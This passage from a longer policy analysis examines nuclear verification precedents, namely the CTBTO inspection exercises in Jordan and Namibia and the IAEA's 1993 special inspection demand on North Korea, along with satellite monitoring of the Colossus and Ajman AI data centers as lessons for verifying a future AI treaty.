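In the script, the monitoring network recorded an event of magnitude 4 at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October 2014 in Maridia, a fictional state in the Middle East. The event did not look like an earthquake to a trained analyst. The network then detected xenon-133 coming from Maridia. A station run by neighboring Alluvia also detected it, and Alluvia requested an inspection.

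The exercise scenario offered a much better case for an inspection than either of the real events, in the Kara Sea and near Lop Nor. Its ground motion was about 18 times stronger than that of the 2020 event near Lop Nor. It also included a xenon detection, which nobody has published for either real event. Alluvia had xenon data from two sources, one shared by all members and one of its own.

Maridia still had an innocent explanation for each part of the evidence. Three tectonic plates meet in the region, and Maridia produced a map showing that the event lay along known faults. It blamed the xenon on a medical isotope plant to the southwest, which was splitting uranium from 20 to 31 October to make molybdenum-99. Maridia needed both explanations to be true, but that would not have been a remarkable coincidence, because earthquakes are frequent there and the plant had been running for more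 than a week when the event occurred.

In the exercise's script, the Executive Council approved the inspection on 3 November. Mackby explains that the exercise began after the vote and that the organizers gave no tally. The CTBTO had rehearsed the launch of an inspection separately in April 2012, and it simulated the Council's decisions then too, according to Sweeney's *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (2013). Without a script, approval would have been far from certain, since the players in the 2013 mock Council considered a similar case and at first fell short of 30 votes.

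### From 1,000 square kilometers to one quarry

The inspection area covered about 1,000 square kilometers beside the Dead Sea, from roughly 420 meters below sea level to mountains more than 1,800 meters above it. It would hold about 140,000 soccer fields, and the 40 inspectors had to narrow it down to places about the size of one, where they could use their slower instruments.

The inspectors worked in the field from 11 November to 4 December. The organizers compressed the initial period into ten days, and the teams worked 12 to 14 hours a day. One team photographed the whole area from helicopters. Others drove out to look for fresh landslides, scraped earth and roads that led nowhere. The inspectors also compared satellite images to see what had changed.

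The team had to set up the aftershock sensors quickly because aftershocks soon fade. Gestermann, Sick and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* that each station had four sensors within about 100 meters. One aim was to record events as small as magnitude −2, which produce ground motion about a million times weaker than a magnitude 4 event at the same distance. The steep terrain caused problems the team had not met in earlier exercises in Austria and Hungary.

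The inspectors marked each suspicious place on the map as a "polygon", and by 20 November they had marked 29. By then they had carried out 137 field missions, counting sampling and laboratory work at the base. Thirty-five of these missions were visits to look at polygons from the ground.

Another flight, more ground visits and updated information from the International Data Centre about where the event had happened then helped the inspectors drop most of the polygons in the south or move them down the list. Remote data was therefore still useful once the inspectors had arrived, which is a good reason for analysts in Vienna to keep working on a signal after the Council has voted.

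One of the two places that stood out was a hillside where a short dirt road ended at a locked, grated door. Someone had recently laid stones there to make a staging area, and the inspectors suspected a tunnel. They put a tube through the top of the door, sucked out air and took it back to the base in a tank. Later they measured gravity on the slope above, because a tunnel has less mass than solid rock.

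On the hillside, an inspector was wiping a pipe for traces of radioactivity when its cap came off in his hand. Maridia's representative objected that inspectors had to ask before touching anything, and threatened to bar the team from the site. The inspector explained that the hinge had already been broken.

The other place was an old quarry. The inspectors saw a pipe sticking out of the ground with wires coming from it, cracked buildings and freshly plowed land. Satellite images showed that someone had upgraded the road to this part of the quarry since September. The upgrade mattered because it came shortly before the event, at a place with wires in the ground. Road work alone is common and proves little. Once Maridia noticed the team's interest, it declared a restricted-access site there, citing security.

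The table shows what the main techniques did. The second column comes largely from a brochure the CTBTO published before the exercise.

| Technique | What the inspectors looked for | Use or result in Jordan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Changes over time | The upgraded road at the quarry |
| Visual search from the air and ground | New roads, disturbed earth, odd structures | The list of 29 places |
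| Multispectral imaging | Altered ground that ordinary photographs may not show | A search for fresh surfaces and imported material |
| Aftershock sensors | Small tremors near the source | Four local events, including one explosion and at least one possible aftershock |
| Gamma-ray detectors | Unusual radiation | Surveys from aircraft, cars and backpacks |
| Samples of soil, plants and dust | Radioactive particles | A check for traces at suspicious places |
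| Gravity measurements | Tunnels and cavities | A survey above the locked door |
| Magnetic and electrical measurements | Pipes, cables, shafts and changes in groundwater | A closer search of a few places |
| Soil-gas sampling | Xenon and argon | The strongest evidence, at the quarry |

### Gas from under the quarry

The inspectors wanted to bring in two geoprobes, large machines that push holes up to about five meters into the ground. Maridia's representative said permission for such equipment usually took three weeks, but Maridia delayed the machines by only a few days, and they arrived on 26 November.

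At the quarry, the team put tubes into the holes and drew air from the soil overnight into a large balloon. They compressed the air into a tank and took it to the base, which had the world's only portable laboratory for analyzing argon. By 2 December they had clearly detected xenon several times. The soil gas contained xenon-133, xenon-131m (a longer-lived form of xenon) and argon-37.

Maridia continued to deny everything. The inspectors had also found iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, which Maridia said came from a spill during a groundwater study that used radioactive tracers. Some of the argon-37 could be natural, since it forms from calcium and limestone is rich in calcium.

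Xenon-133 was the hardest gas to explain away. The spill might also have accounted for some of the xenon-131m, because a small share of iodine-131 decays into that isotope, but it could not have produced xenon-133. Releases from a distant isotope plant would have drifted over the whole region, so it would be odd to find them concentrated in the soil of one quarry. The xenon in the soil was therefore much stronger evidence than the xenon that had justified the request.

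On 6 December both sides signed a document recording the preliminary findings. One expert told Mackby that the gas levels could be considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, but the verdict on Maridia would have been up to the member states.

### How the organizers made the evidence

Experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States designed the scenario. They studied 150 possible locations to find the best place to try the techniques. Nobody has ever tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan, so there were no old craters or contamination to use, and the designers had to supply nearly everything the inspectors would find.

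Much of the simulated evidence in Jordan was physical. Labak, Sussman and colleagues (2016) report in *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* that the designers altered the ground in places and buried borehole casings and pipes at shallow depth. They also set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals. The magnitude 4 event was only modeled, so the explosions probably supplied the small local signals for the aftershock sensors. To simulate radioactive evidence, the organizers added noble gas to some samples before the laboratory analyzed them.

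| Evidence | How the organizers made it | What the result can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original event | They modeled it | That inspectors can plan a search from such data | That the network would detect and locate a real test |
| Local tremors | They set off three chemical explosions | That the sensors can record small shocks nearby | That a real test would cause aftershocks during the inspection |
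| Disturbed ground, pipes and casings | They built or buried them | That inspectors can find such objects | That a state hiding a test would leave them there |
| Xenon and argon | They added radioactive gas to samples | That the laboratory can recognize the gas | That the gas would reach the surface |

Adding gas to the samples was sensible because it avoided releasing radioactive gas across the countryside, but it skipped the most uncertain step. In a real case, the gas has to rise through the rock, and the inspectors have to be there while enough of it remains. When the geoprobes arrived, 29 days after the event, about 2% of any xenon-133 and 56% of any argon-37 would have remained after radioactive decay. Whether an instrument could measure the remaining xenon would depend on how much had leaked out, an amount the organizers chose in Jordan.

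The search was a more genuine test. The inspectors did not know the scenario, and the organizers could put gas into quarry samples only if the inspectors collected some. The inspectors had to decide where to go, negotiate access, collect the samples and keep track of them. They also had to consider that Maridia might be innocent, since the accused state in the 2008 exercise had been.

Even so, the organizers influenced the search. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who led the designers, told Mackby that the exercise had to be "temporally logical to narrow the search area". In other words, the clues had to narrow the search within the available time. A control team also introduced new information to keep the inspectors within the script and make sure they practiced what they had come to practice.

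Organizers call such interventions "injects". In *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, de Silva (2025) accepts that they are necessary but warns that they partly change what the inspectors focus on. This makes it hard to know how much of the narrowing from 29 places to one the inspectors achieved on their own. A real violator would want any clues to lead nowhere or to the wrong place.

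### Costs and faults

The CTBTO spent about $10 million on the exercise, and the European Union and ten countries contributed money, equipment and services worth another $10 million. The total was roughly three times the cost of the exercise in Kazakhstan. The new exercise was far more complete, with about 150 tons of equipment instead of 50, and this time the US government also sent experts.

The inspectors in Jordan used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows. They left out drilling and resonance seismometry, a method of looking for cavities by recording natural vibrations in the ground. According to *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by CTBTO officials Summers and Bramnik, the team fully practiced eight techniques but may have only partly tried the other seven, including the xenon and argon measurements. For several of the most important techniques,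 the CTBTO relied on equipment or other help from member states.

Experts who watched the exercise thought well of it overall, but told Mackby about a number of faults:

- Some inspectors missed obvious signs.
- The team underestimated how long it would take to reach some places.
- It did not study its data closely enough to rule out places where nobody could have carried out a test.
- It took too few samples and was slow to find the iodine-131 at the quarry.
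- A high-resolution camera failed on the first flight, and some radiation detectors also malfunctioned.

The experts thought the CTBTO should have tested its equipment more often while it was in storage. The team also faced local problems that no one in Vienna could have fixed. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, which cost the team some data, and inspectors needed permission from landowners and Bedouin herders to set up instruments or survey their land.

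The slow discovery of the iodine is probably the most serious of these faults, because iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days and a real trace would have been decaying while the inspectors looked for it. Some of the other mistakes were due to the compressed schedule. A real team would have more time, but more of the evidence would decay before it finished.

### Is hiding a test "absolutely hopeless"?

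In the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), Lassina Zerbo, then head of the organization, said the Jordan exercise had shown the world that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. He also said the CTBTO had now "mastered all components of the verification regime".

The exercise cannot support that claim, because it started with an event that the network had already detected and located and the Council had already voted to investigate. A state might be able to hide a much smaller explosion, or one in a large cavity, so well that nobody could make a convincing request for an inspection. The US allegation about Lop Nor concerns an event of this kind.

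Maridia was also quite cooperative for a violator. It complained and delayed, but it let heavy machines take the samples that exposed it. If it had insisted on the three-week delay it first mentioned, about 94% of any remaining xenon-133 would have decayed. It could also have refused altogether, which would have looked suspicious but left the inspectors without their best evidence.

The 2014 exercise in Jordan was a single trial, and a search method that failed half the time would still have had an even chance of succeeding in it. To estimate how often inspectors would find a hidden test, the CTBTO would need many exercises at different sites, including some where little or no gas escaped. It is unlikely to hold that many, because each would cost $20 million. Computer models could provide some of the missing evidence, as could small field trials in which a team tries to find a harmless tracer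 gas released deep underground.

John Walker, who had played the difficult host in 2008, led the evaluation in Jordan. He was more careful than Zerbo and called the exercise successful "on its own terms", which seems right. A research fellowship paper published by the CTBTO (2026) finds compelling evidence in both exercises that inspections are reliable, but the long list of delays and failures in the paper suggests a more modest conclusion.

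Zerbo's claim is easier to defend in a weaker form, which is that a government testing in secret would be taking a serious risk if inspectors reached the right place in time. Mackby writes that it would be unusual for no gas at all to escape from an underground explosion. A government planning a test could not be sure that its site would be an exception, or that its workers would leave nothing suspicious on the surface.

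### Namibia instead of Sri Lanka

The CTBTO originally planned to hold its third large exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025. Its *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* announced the choice in July 2023, after officials had visited the country and judged that it met their criteria, which included a large and fairly remote area, enough local support and a government committed to the treaty. Sri Lankan officials were still preparing in January 2025 and expected the event to bring in more than 10 million euros, according to the Sri Lankan Ministry of Defence's *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025).

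By September 2025, CTBTO staff were presenting plans to hold the exercise in Namibia instead of Sri Lanka. Namibia had offered to host, and the CTBTO (2025) confirmed it as the new host that November. The announcement does not mention Sri Lanka, and the reason for the change is not public. The plans also grew; for Sri Lanka, the CTBTO had expected to send about 120 tons of equipment and at least 180 people.

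Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part in Namibia and that the CTBTO shipped about 150 tons of equipment there. The exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November and was based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026; N$ is the Namibian dollar) reports that by 16 October the teams had begun to search an area of about 900 square kilometers for planted sites.

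The area includes desert, dry riverbeds and the Rössing uranium mine. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) points out that some of its soil is naturally rich in uranium. This makes the area a good place to practice handling misleading signals. Natural radioactivity can produce hotspots in a radiation survey, and mine blasts can show up on aftershock sensors. Uranium atoms also occasionally split on their own, which can leave tiny traces of xenon in the ground. Inspectors who had trained only where such signals are rare might give them too much weight.

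It is less clear how much the inspectors in Namibia had to rely on their own measurements. The organizers planned to use a fictional scenario and artificially generated data, with no explosions and no added radioactive material. If they kept to that plan, the inspectors had less physical evidence to find than those in Jordan, where the designers set off real charges and gave the laboratory real radioactive gas to detect. The inspectors in Namibia could still look for planted objects and run their instruments, but any radioactive evidence of a nuclear explosion must have been a reading prepared in advance.

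Prepared readings are cheaper and safer, and they let the organizers test whether inspectors draw sensible conclusions from a difficult set of results. They do not show whether a detector in the desert would have picked up a weak signal. An inspector who receives a file showing xenon also has no reason to doubt the instrument, although faulty equipment was a problem in Jordan.

The organizers have not said publicly whether the fictional state was guilty. The Namibian government planned daily briefings during the exercise, according to Namib Times' *Namibia to Host Historic Global Nuclear Monitoring Exercise* (2026), but no findings were public by early December 2026. A proper evaluation will probably take much longer. After the Jordan exercise, the CTBTO planned two workshops and allowed about a year to turn the lessons into a plan.

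There is also no public sign that anyone in the Namibia exercise played out the inspection request or the Council's vote. In its 2023 announcement, the CTBTO said these exercises include all four phases of an inspection, starting with the launch, when the request and the vote take place. But the brochure for the Jordan exercise also listed a launch phase, and that exercise began after the vote. Unless the CTBTO reports otherwise, it is safest to assume that the inspectors in Namibia also started with an approval that nobody had debated.

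### The three exercises compared

| | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Namibia 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Former Soviet test site | Dead Sea region, with no history of testing | Desert with uranium mining |
| Search area | 1,000 square kilometers | About 1,000 square kilometers | About 900 square kilometers |
| Length | 23 days | Five weeks | Six weeks |
| People involved | Nearly 200 | More than 200 | About 250 |
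| Equipment | About 50 tons | 150 tons | About 150 tons |
| Techniques | Four in full, five in part | Eight in full, seven at least in part | 14 fully available, three partly |
| What had happened in the script | An earthquake during preparations for a test | A nuclear explosion | Not public |
| Radioactive evidence of a new explosion | Invented results | Radioactive gas added to samples | Artificial data |
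| Council's approval | In the script | In the script | No public sign of a played vote |

The inspectors reached the right answer in both exercises whose scripts are public. This is encouraging, but in each case the organizers decided what the laboratory would find.

The improvement in techniques is easier to establish. Summers and Bramnik classed 14 of the 17 techniques as fully available for Namibia, including the xenon measurements for which the CTBTO had needed outside help in Jordan. Drilling existed only as a concept. Accounts of how many techniques inspectors used in Kazakhstan range from eight to ten, partly because it is unclear what should count. Summers and Bramnik list argon-37 in Kazakhstan as a demonstration only, which probably explains why reports disagree about whether the inspectors analyzed their air samples.

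Measuring argon in the field remains a weak point. Member states helped make the portable laboratory available in Jordan, but in 2025 the CTBTO was still developing its own field method and could only offer analysis elsewhere. Argon-37 decays slowly enough for samples to be sent to a distant laboratory, but inspectors would have to choose their next sampling sites before the results came back.

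## North Korea in 1993: an inspection demanded on satellite evidence

The test-ban treaty requires a triggering event, but the only sign of a suspected AI cluster would be a building that looks suspicious from above. The closest precedent is the IAEA's demand in February 1993 to enter two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center. There had been no explosion there, but satellite pictures showed a hidden floor beneath one building and a buried waste store with trees planted over it.

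### Who can order a special inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the IAEA checks that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Each state declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, normally at agreed places. In a special inspection, they make extra visits or go to other places. North Korea's agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allows a special inspection if the agency considers the state's information, including its explanations, "not adequate" for the agency to do its job, even if no other state has made an accusation.

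The agency's Director General makes the request after consulting the state. The agreements set no fixed period of notice, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1992). Access to additional places still needs the state's agreement, and a dispute about it can go to arbitration. But the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without waiting for an arbitrator. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

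Some specialists have said that the power to call a special inspection makes a request for access legally binding. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) calls this a misreading of the agreements. The objection seems right about the Director General's own request, since the text provides for access "in agreement with" the state, but a decision by the Board carries much more weight.

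The Board had recently discussed this power because Iraq had hidden a weapons program from inspectors. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections but expected them only on "rare occasions", according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). The British government understood the right to cover places that a state had not declared (Hansard, November 1992). The agency first tried to use it that way a year after the Board's decision.

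### Samples that did not match the declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it declared its nuclear material and installations. These included the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon for reprocessing, or chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, using damaged rods from a small reactor.

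Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier plutonium isotopes, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have matching isotope proportions. Analysts can also estimate when the plutonium was separated, because plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate and reprocessing removes the americium already there.

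By July 1992 the results did not fit the declaration. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix later compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match. The mismatch implied that there was more of each somewhere. The analyses also suggested several rounds of reprocessing instead of one, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

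North Korea had probably not expected this. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, recorded conversations from a US national laboratory, the former inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that North Korean officials readily allowed the sampling. The agency's laboratory methods had improved quickly because of its work in Iraq, and the North Koreans did not know how much a smear sample could reveal.

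### A hidden floor and a buried waste store

The inspectors now had reason to look for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. Separating five kilograms would leave about 1,000 cubic meters, enough to fill a cube ten meters on each side.

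North Korea had told the agency that it could visit any site it wished, and in September 1992 agency officials went to two sites at Yongbyon that they suspected were connected with waste. They decided that one was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, near the Radiochemical Laboratory, the North Koreans showed them a building that held some military equipment and said it had one story. Satellite pictures taken at different stages of its construction later revealed a lower story, now hidden by landscaping, that the officials had not found. Its layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste.

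That fall, further pictures showed people covering another site with earth. They had also removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. The site resembled a waste store that the agency already knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) explains that the Soviet Union had helped buyers of its research reactors build such stores. Analysts call this place the Old Waste Site, and they call the building with the hidden floor Building 500.

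| Evidence | What it showed | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples from the declared plant | The declaration was wrong or incomplete | The amount of missing plutonium and the location of the waste |
| The visit to Building 500 | Military equipment on the visible floor | What was underneath |
| Pictures of its construction | A lower floor that looked designed for waste | Whether it held any |
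| Pictures of the Old Waste Site | Someone disguising what looked like a waste store | What was in it |

The pictures would have made a much weaker case without the samples. Many buildings have basements, and the agency had just dropped its suspicions about one site after a visit. North Korea disguised the Old Waste Site while inspectors were asking about waste, which was more incriminating but still could not show that any plutonium was missing. With only the samples, the agency would have known that North Korea's account was wrong but not which sites to ask to inspect.

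### From a quiet request to a deadline

Blix first tried to avoid a special inspection. On 30 November and 1 December he asked North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, for access to the suspected sites as an ordinary visit under North Korea's own invitation. He thought this would be less dramatic. The minister did not refuse outright, but later messages brought no agreement. A senior team made no progress in Pyongyang in January.

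| Date in 1993 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 9 February | Blix formally requests a special inspection of both sites, with samples |
| 15 February | North Korea offers more talks but no access |
| 25 February | The Board calls access "essential and urgent" and asks Blix to report within a month |
| 10 March | North Korea puts off the inspectors, citing a US–South Korean military exercise |
| 12 March | It announces that it will leave the NPT |
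| 16 March | It says it "cannot receive" inspection teams |
| 19 March | Blix warns that he will report non-compliance on 31 March unless inspectors get access |
| 30 March | North Korea offers to consult, but not about special inspections |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and decides to report it to the Security Council |

The Board met behind closed doors in February because the evidence included confidential safeguards information. Its members had to sit quietly while agency staff presented the laboratory findings and then pictures of the waste site before and after its burial. Perricos remembers this as the first such presentation to the Board, which usually heard only statements and discussion. He believes the pictures were enough to persuade the members. The Board adopted the February resolution without a vote.

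The process was slow by the standards of the test-ban treaty. About seven months passed between the first inconsistencies and the formal request, and another 51 days between the request and the finding of non-compliance. The delay did less harm than it would have after a nuclear test, because plutonium and its waste leave traces that last for decades. The greater danger was that North Korea would move the waste or alter the sites.

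### Intelligence from an enemy

North Korea said that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency did not name the third party in its report, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States had supplied some of the information. In its withdrawal statement, North Korea called this intelligence a fabrication by a country with which it was still formally at war. It argued that giving in would legitimize American espionage and lead the United States to demand access to one military site after another. It also complained of a double standard, since the agency had ignored its demand for an inspection of US bases in South Korea.

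The agency answered that its doubts came from its own samples and North Korea's data. It said that once it had those doubts, it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. Blix added that military equipment did not exempt a site from inspection, least of all a site inside a nuclear center. He offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still do their work and take samples.

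This convincingly answers the charge of fabrication. The United States could conceivably have forged a photograph, but North Korea itself had given the inspectors the plutonium and waste. The agency could also compare the pictures with a building its officials had visited and with a similar site in Iraq.

Having an impartial agency check the evidence is a weaker answer to the fear of being singled out. Even if every picture is real, the government that supplies them chooses which ones to share, and it is unlikely to share pictures of its allies. The agency cannot see what that government leaves out. A demand for entry to a military building could also benefit the supplier, however carefully the inspectors behaved.

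The agency now depends less on any one government for pictures. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, date the change to 1999, when a satellite first offered civilian users images at one-meter resolution. Later satellites have photographed the whole planet daily, so inspectors can check a tip against an independent archive. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that inspectors still rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities, much as a request for a test-ban inspection may rest on a state's own technical information.

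### The sites stayed closed

In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and meet its obligations, but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June North Korea suspended the withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. It did not open the two sites. In March 1994 it admitted inspectors to its declared facilities but, as the IAEA reported, stopped them from doing some of the agreed work at the Radiochemical Laboratory. It left the IAEA in June but remained a party to the NPT.

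In October 1994, after a visit by former President Jimmy Carter, the United States and North Korea reached a deal known as the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. It would not have to let the IAEA verify its 1992 declaration until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, but it would have to do so before receiving their key nuclear parts.

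The deal was defensible, since freezing plutonium production was arguably worth more than an exact account of past production. But it put off the inspection for years and left North Korea in control of the evidence. In a letter to the Security Council, Blix (1996) reported no progress on preserving the information needed to check the declaration. The deal broke down in late 2002, and North Korea disabled the agency's seals and surveillance equipment that December, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002). North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

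There is no public record of inspectors reaching the hidden floor or the buried store. The agency has had no access to any site in North Korea since April 2009, and UN News (2025) reported in June that the agency was still monitoring the country from a distance. In March 2023, 38 North saw new work at the Old Waste Site that seemed to be uncovering the old structure. Its analysts could not tell whether North Korea meant to demolish the structure or build over it, but either would make the site harder to verify.

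Blix had strong evidence, since the samples gave him a reason to search and the pictures showed him where. The Board supported his request without a vote, but North Korea could still refuse because neither the agency nor the Board could force entry to a building. Refusing access was itself a breach, so the Board did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium. The finding of a breach led to a diplomatic crisis and then a bargain, but the question the inspection was meant to answer stayed open. North Korea was also unusually isolated, and a government with more trade and allies to lose might have decided differently.

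### Two special inspections in thirty years

The agency had arranged one other special inspection, in Romania in 1992. The new government there requested it in May to clear up secret plutonium experiments from the time of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and Blix reported the results in September, with little publicity. There is no public sign that the agency has formally invoked its special inspection power since 1993.

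The Carnegie Endowment (2009) blames the North Korean crisis for making the agency hesitant to use special inspections, even when they were warranted. Perricos says the reluctance is older, because a special inspection marks a state as a suspect. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, writes in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that some people took the Board's phrase "rare occasions" to mean that the agency need never use the power. He thought the phrase meant only that most states would give no cause for a special inspection.

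Heinonen was writing in 2010 about a building in Syria that Israel had reportedly bombed three years earlier. Satellite images and purchasing records suggested it had been a reactor, and inspectors had found uranium particles there. The case resembled the North Korean one, but the agency's new head, Yukiya Amano, told VOA that he would keep asking Syria for voluntary access, while keeping a special inspection as an option.

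Inspectors also now do some of this work by easier methods, much as they do under the chemical weapons ban. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Baker finds that inspectors investigate suspected undeclared sites much more often under these protocols, because doing so is politically easier.

The Board still uses the language of 1993 when a state refuses access. In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution calling it "essential and urgent" that Iran account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), does not mention a special inspection. The agency had lost access to key Iranian sites after Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council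 (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking for access a month later.

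## What satellites and power data show of an AI data center: Memphis and Ajman

In North Korea the IAEA had plutonium samples as well as satellite pictures. A government that suspected another country of hiding an AI cluster would have no equivalent of the samples and would have to rely mainly on pictures and whatever it could learn about the site's power supply. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, a trained imagery analyst compared pictures of two large data centers with what companies and officials had said about them. One is a 100-megawatt site that the firm Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The other is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had installed about 200,000 AI chips.

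The industry usually gives the size of a data center in megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a 100-megawatt site can draw roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and public records, and has published its own figures for Memphis. Someone who had worked on Epoch's database wrote the Federation's study, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.

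### Eighteen months of pictures from Ajman

The analyst used only free images. Most came from Google Earth, and two came from the European satellite Sentinel-2, whose images are much coarser, with each pixel covering ten meters on the ground.

| Date of image | What was visible | What Khazna said around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units | Nothing yet |
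| 14 October 2024 (Sentinel-2) | The outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground | 15 October: work has begun, and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 16 November 2024 | The dark strip is the start of a paved road | |
| 3 April 2025 | Foundations still missing in the east | 21 April: the steel structures are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, going down over a dark base layer | |
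| 22 August 2025 | Metal framework close to complete, with some foundation still bare | |
| 13 November 2025 (Sentinel-2) | Much more of the roof | |

The pictures support Khazna's first announcement, since digging had clearly started by 14 October, but they contradict the second. The Federation of American Scientists bases the contradiction mainly on the 3 April image, which was taken 18 days before the press release and so isn't quite enough by itself. The later pictures are better evidence because they show the framework still going up in the summer. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

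The schedule slipped as well. Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* gave the original date as the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 Gulf Construction was reporting December 2026 for the first phase. That date still stood in February 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026). If an AI agreement had required states to report when a cluster would start running, free satellite images would have been enough to show that the first date was wrong. But builders are often optimistic and late, so a wrong date would be poor evidence of cheating.

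In the picture of Ajman from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, an analyst who didn't know the plans would have seen two building yards near a housing development. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. The Federation's account of Ajman mentions none of these on the new building, even in the last picture. So the images from the first 18 months would probably have fitted a very large warehouse about as well as a data center.

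### Memphis, where the building was already there

In Memphis, xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, so there was no large new building to notice. The first sign in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the site, is a road that appeared on 24 April 2024. The project became public in June, but a speaker at the press conference refused to give the location "due to global security concerns". According to NPR (2024), some city council members had heard about the project only the night before or that day.

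Epoch estimates that the site was running the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, about 19 weeks after the road appeared. This is unusually fast. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch's database take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Nineteen weeks would be long enough for an inspection on the test-ban treaty's schedule, but it is shorter than the seven months the IAEA took to go from its first doubts about North Korea to a formal request.

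The Federation's analyst used one sharp image of the Memphis site, from 19 October 2025, to identify the parts of a working data center, but did not trace its construction. The main building has a flat white roof and could serve almost any purpose. The equipment around it is more distinctive. The analyst identified three substations (gray lots full of thin steel frames), gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, thinner boxes that are probably backup generators, cooling towers with a few large fans each, and chillers with many small ones.

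The study also draws on published records for Memphis, which it lacks for Ajman. In July 2024 the city's utility published a satellite image marking an existing 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. The analyst saw that a third substation was about the same size as the second and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's figures agree with this estimate. In May 2025 it said xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 142 of them from the new substation, and had asked for 150 more.

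The result is good, but the test was easy because the utility had published its figures months before the image was taken and the analyst was comparing two substations on the same site. In a country where nobody publishes such a map, an analyst would have to guess the capacity from the equipment alone. The Federation also warns that substations in hot countries may be indoors.

### What each signal measures

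The table covers the six kinds of evidence that bear on these two sites.

| Signal | What it measures | How early it appears | Who can obtain it | What else produces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land clearing and buildings | The size of the site and the stage of construction | Often a year or more before operation; 19 weeks or less at Colossus 1 | Anyone, from free images | Warehouses, factories, housing |
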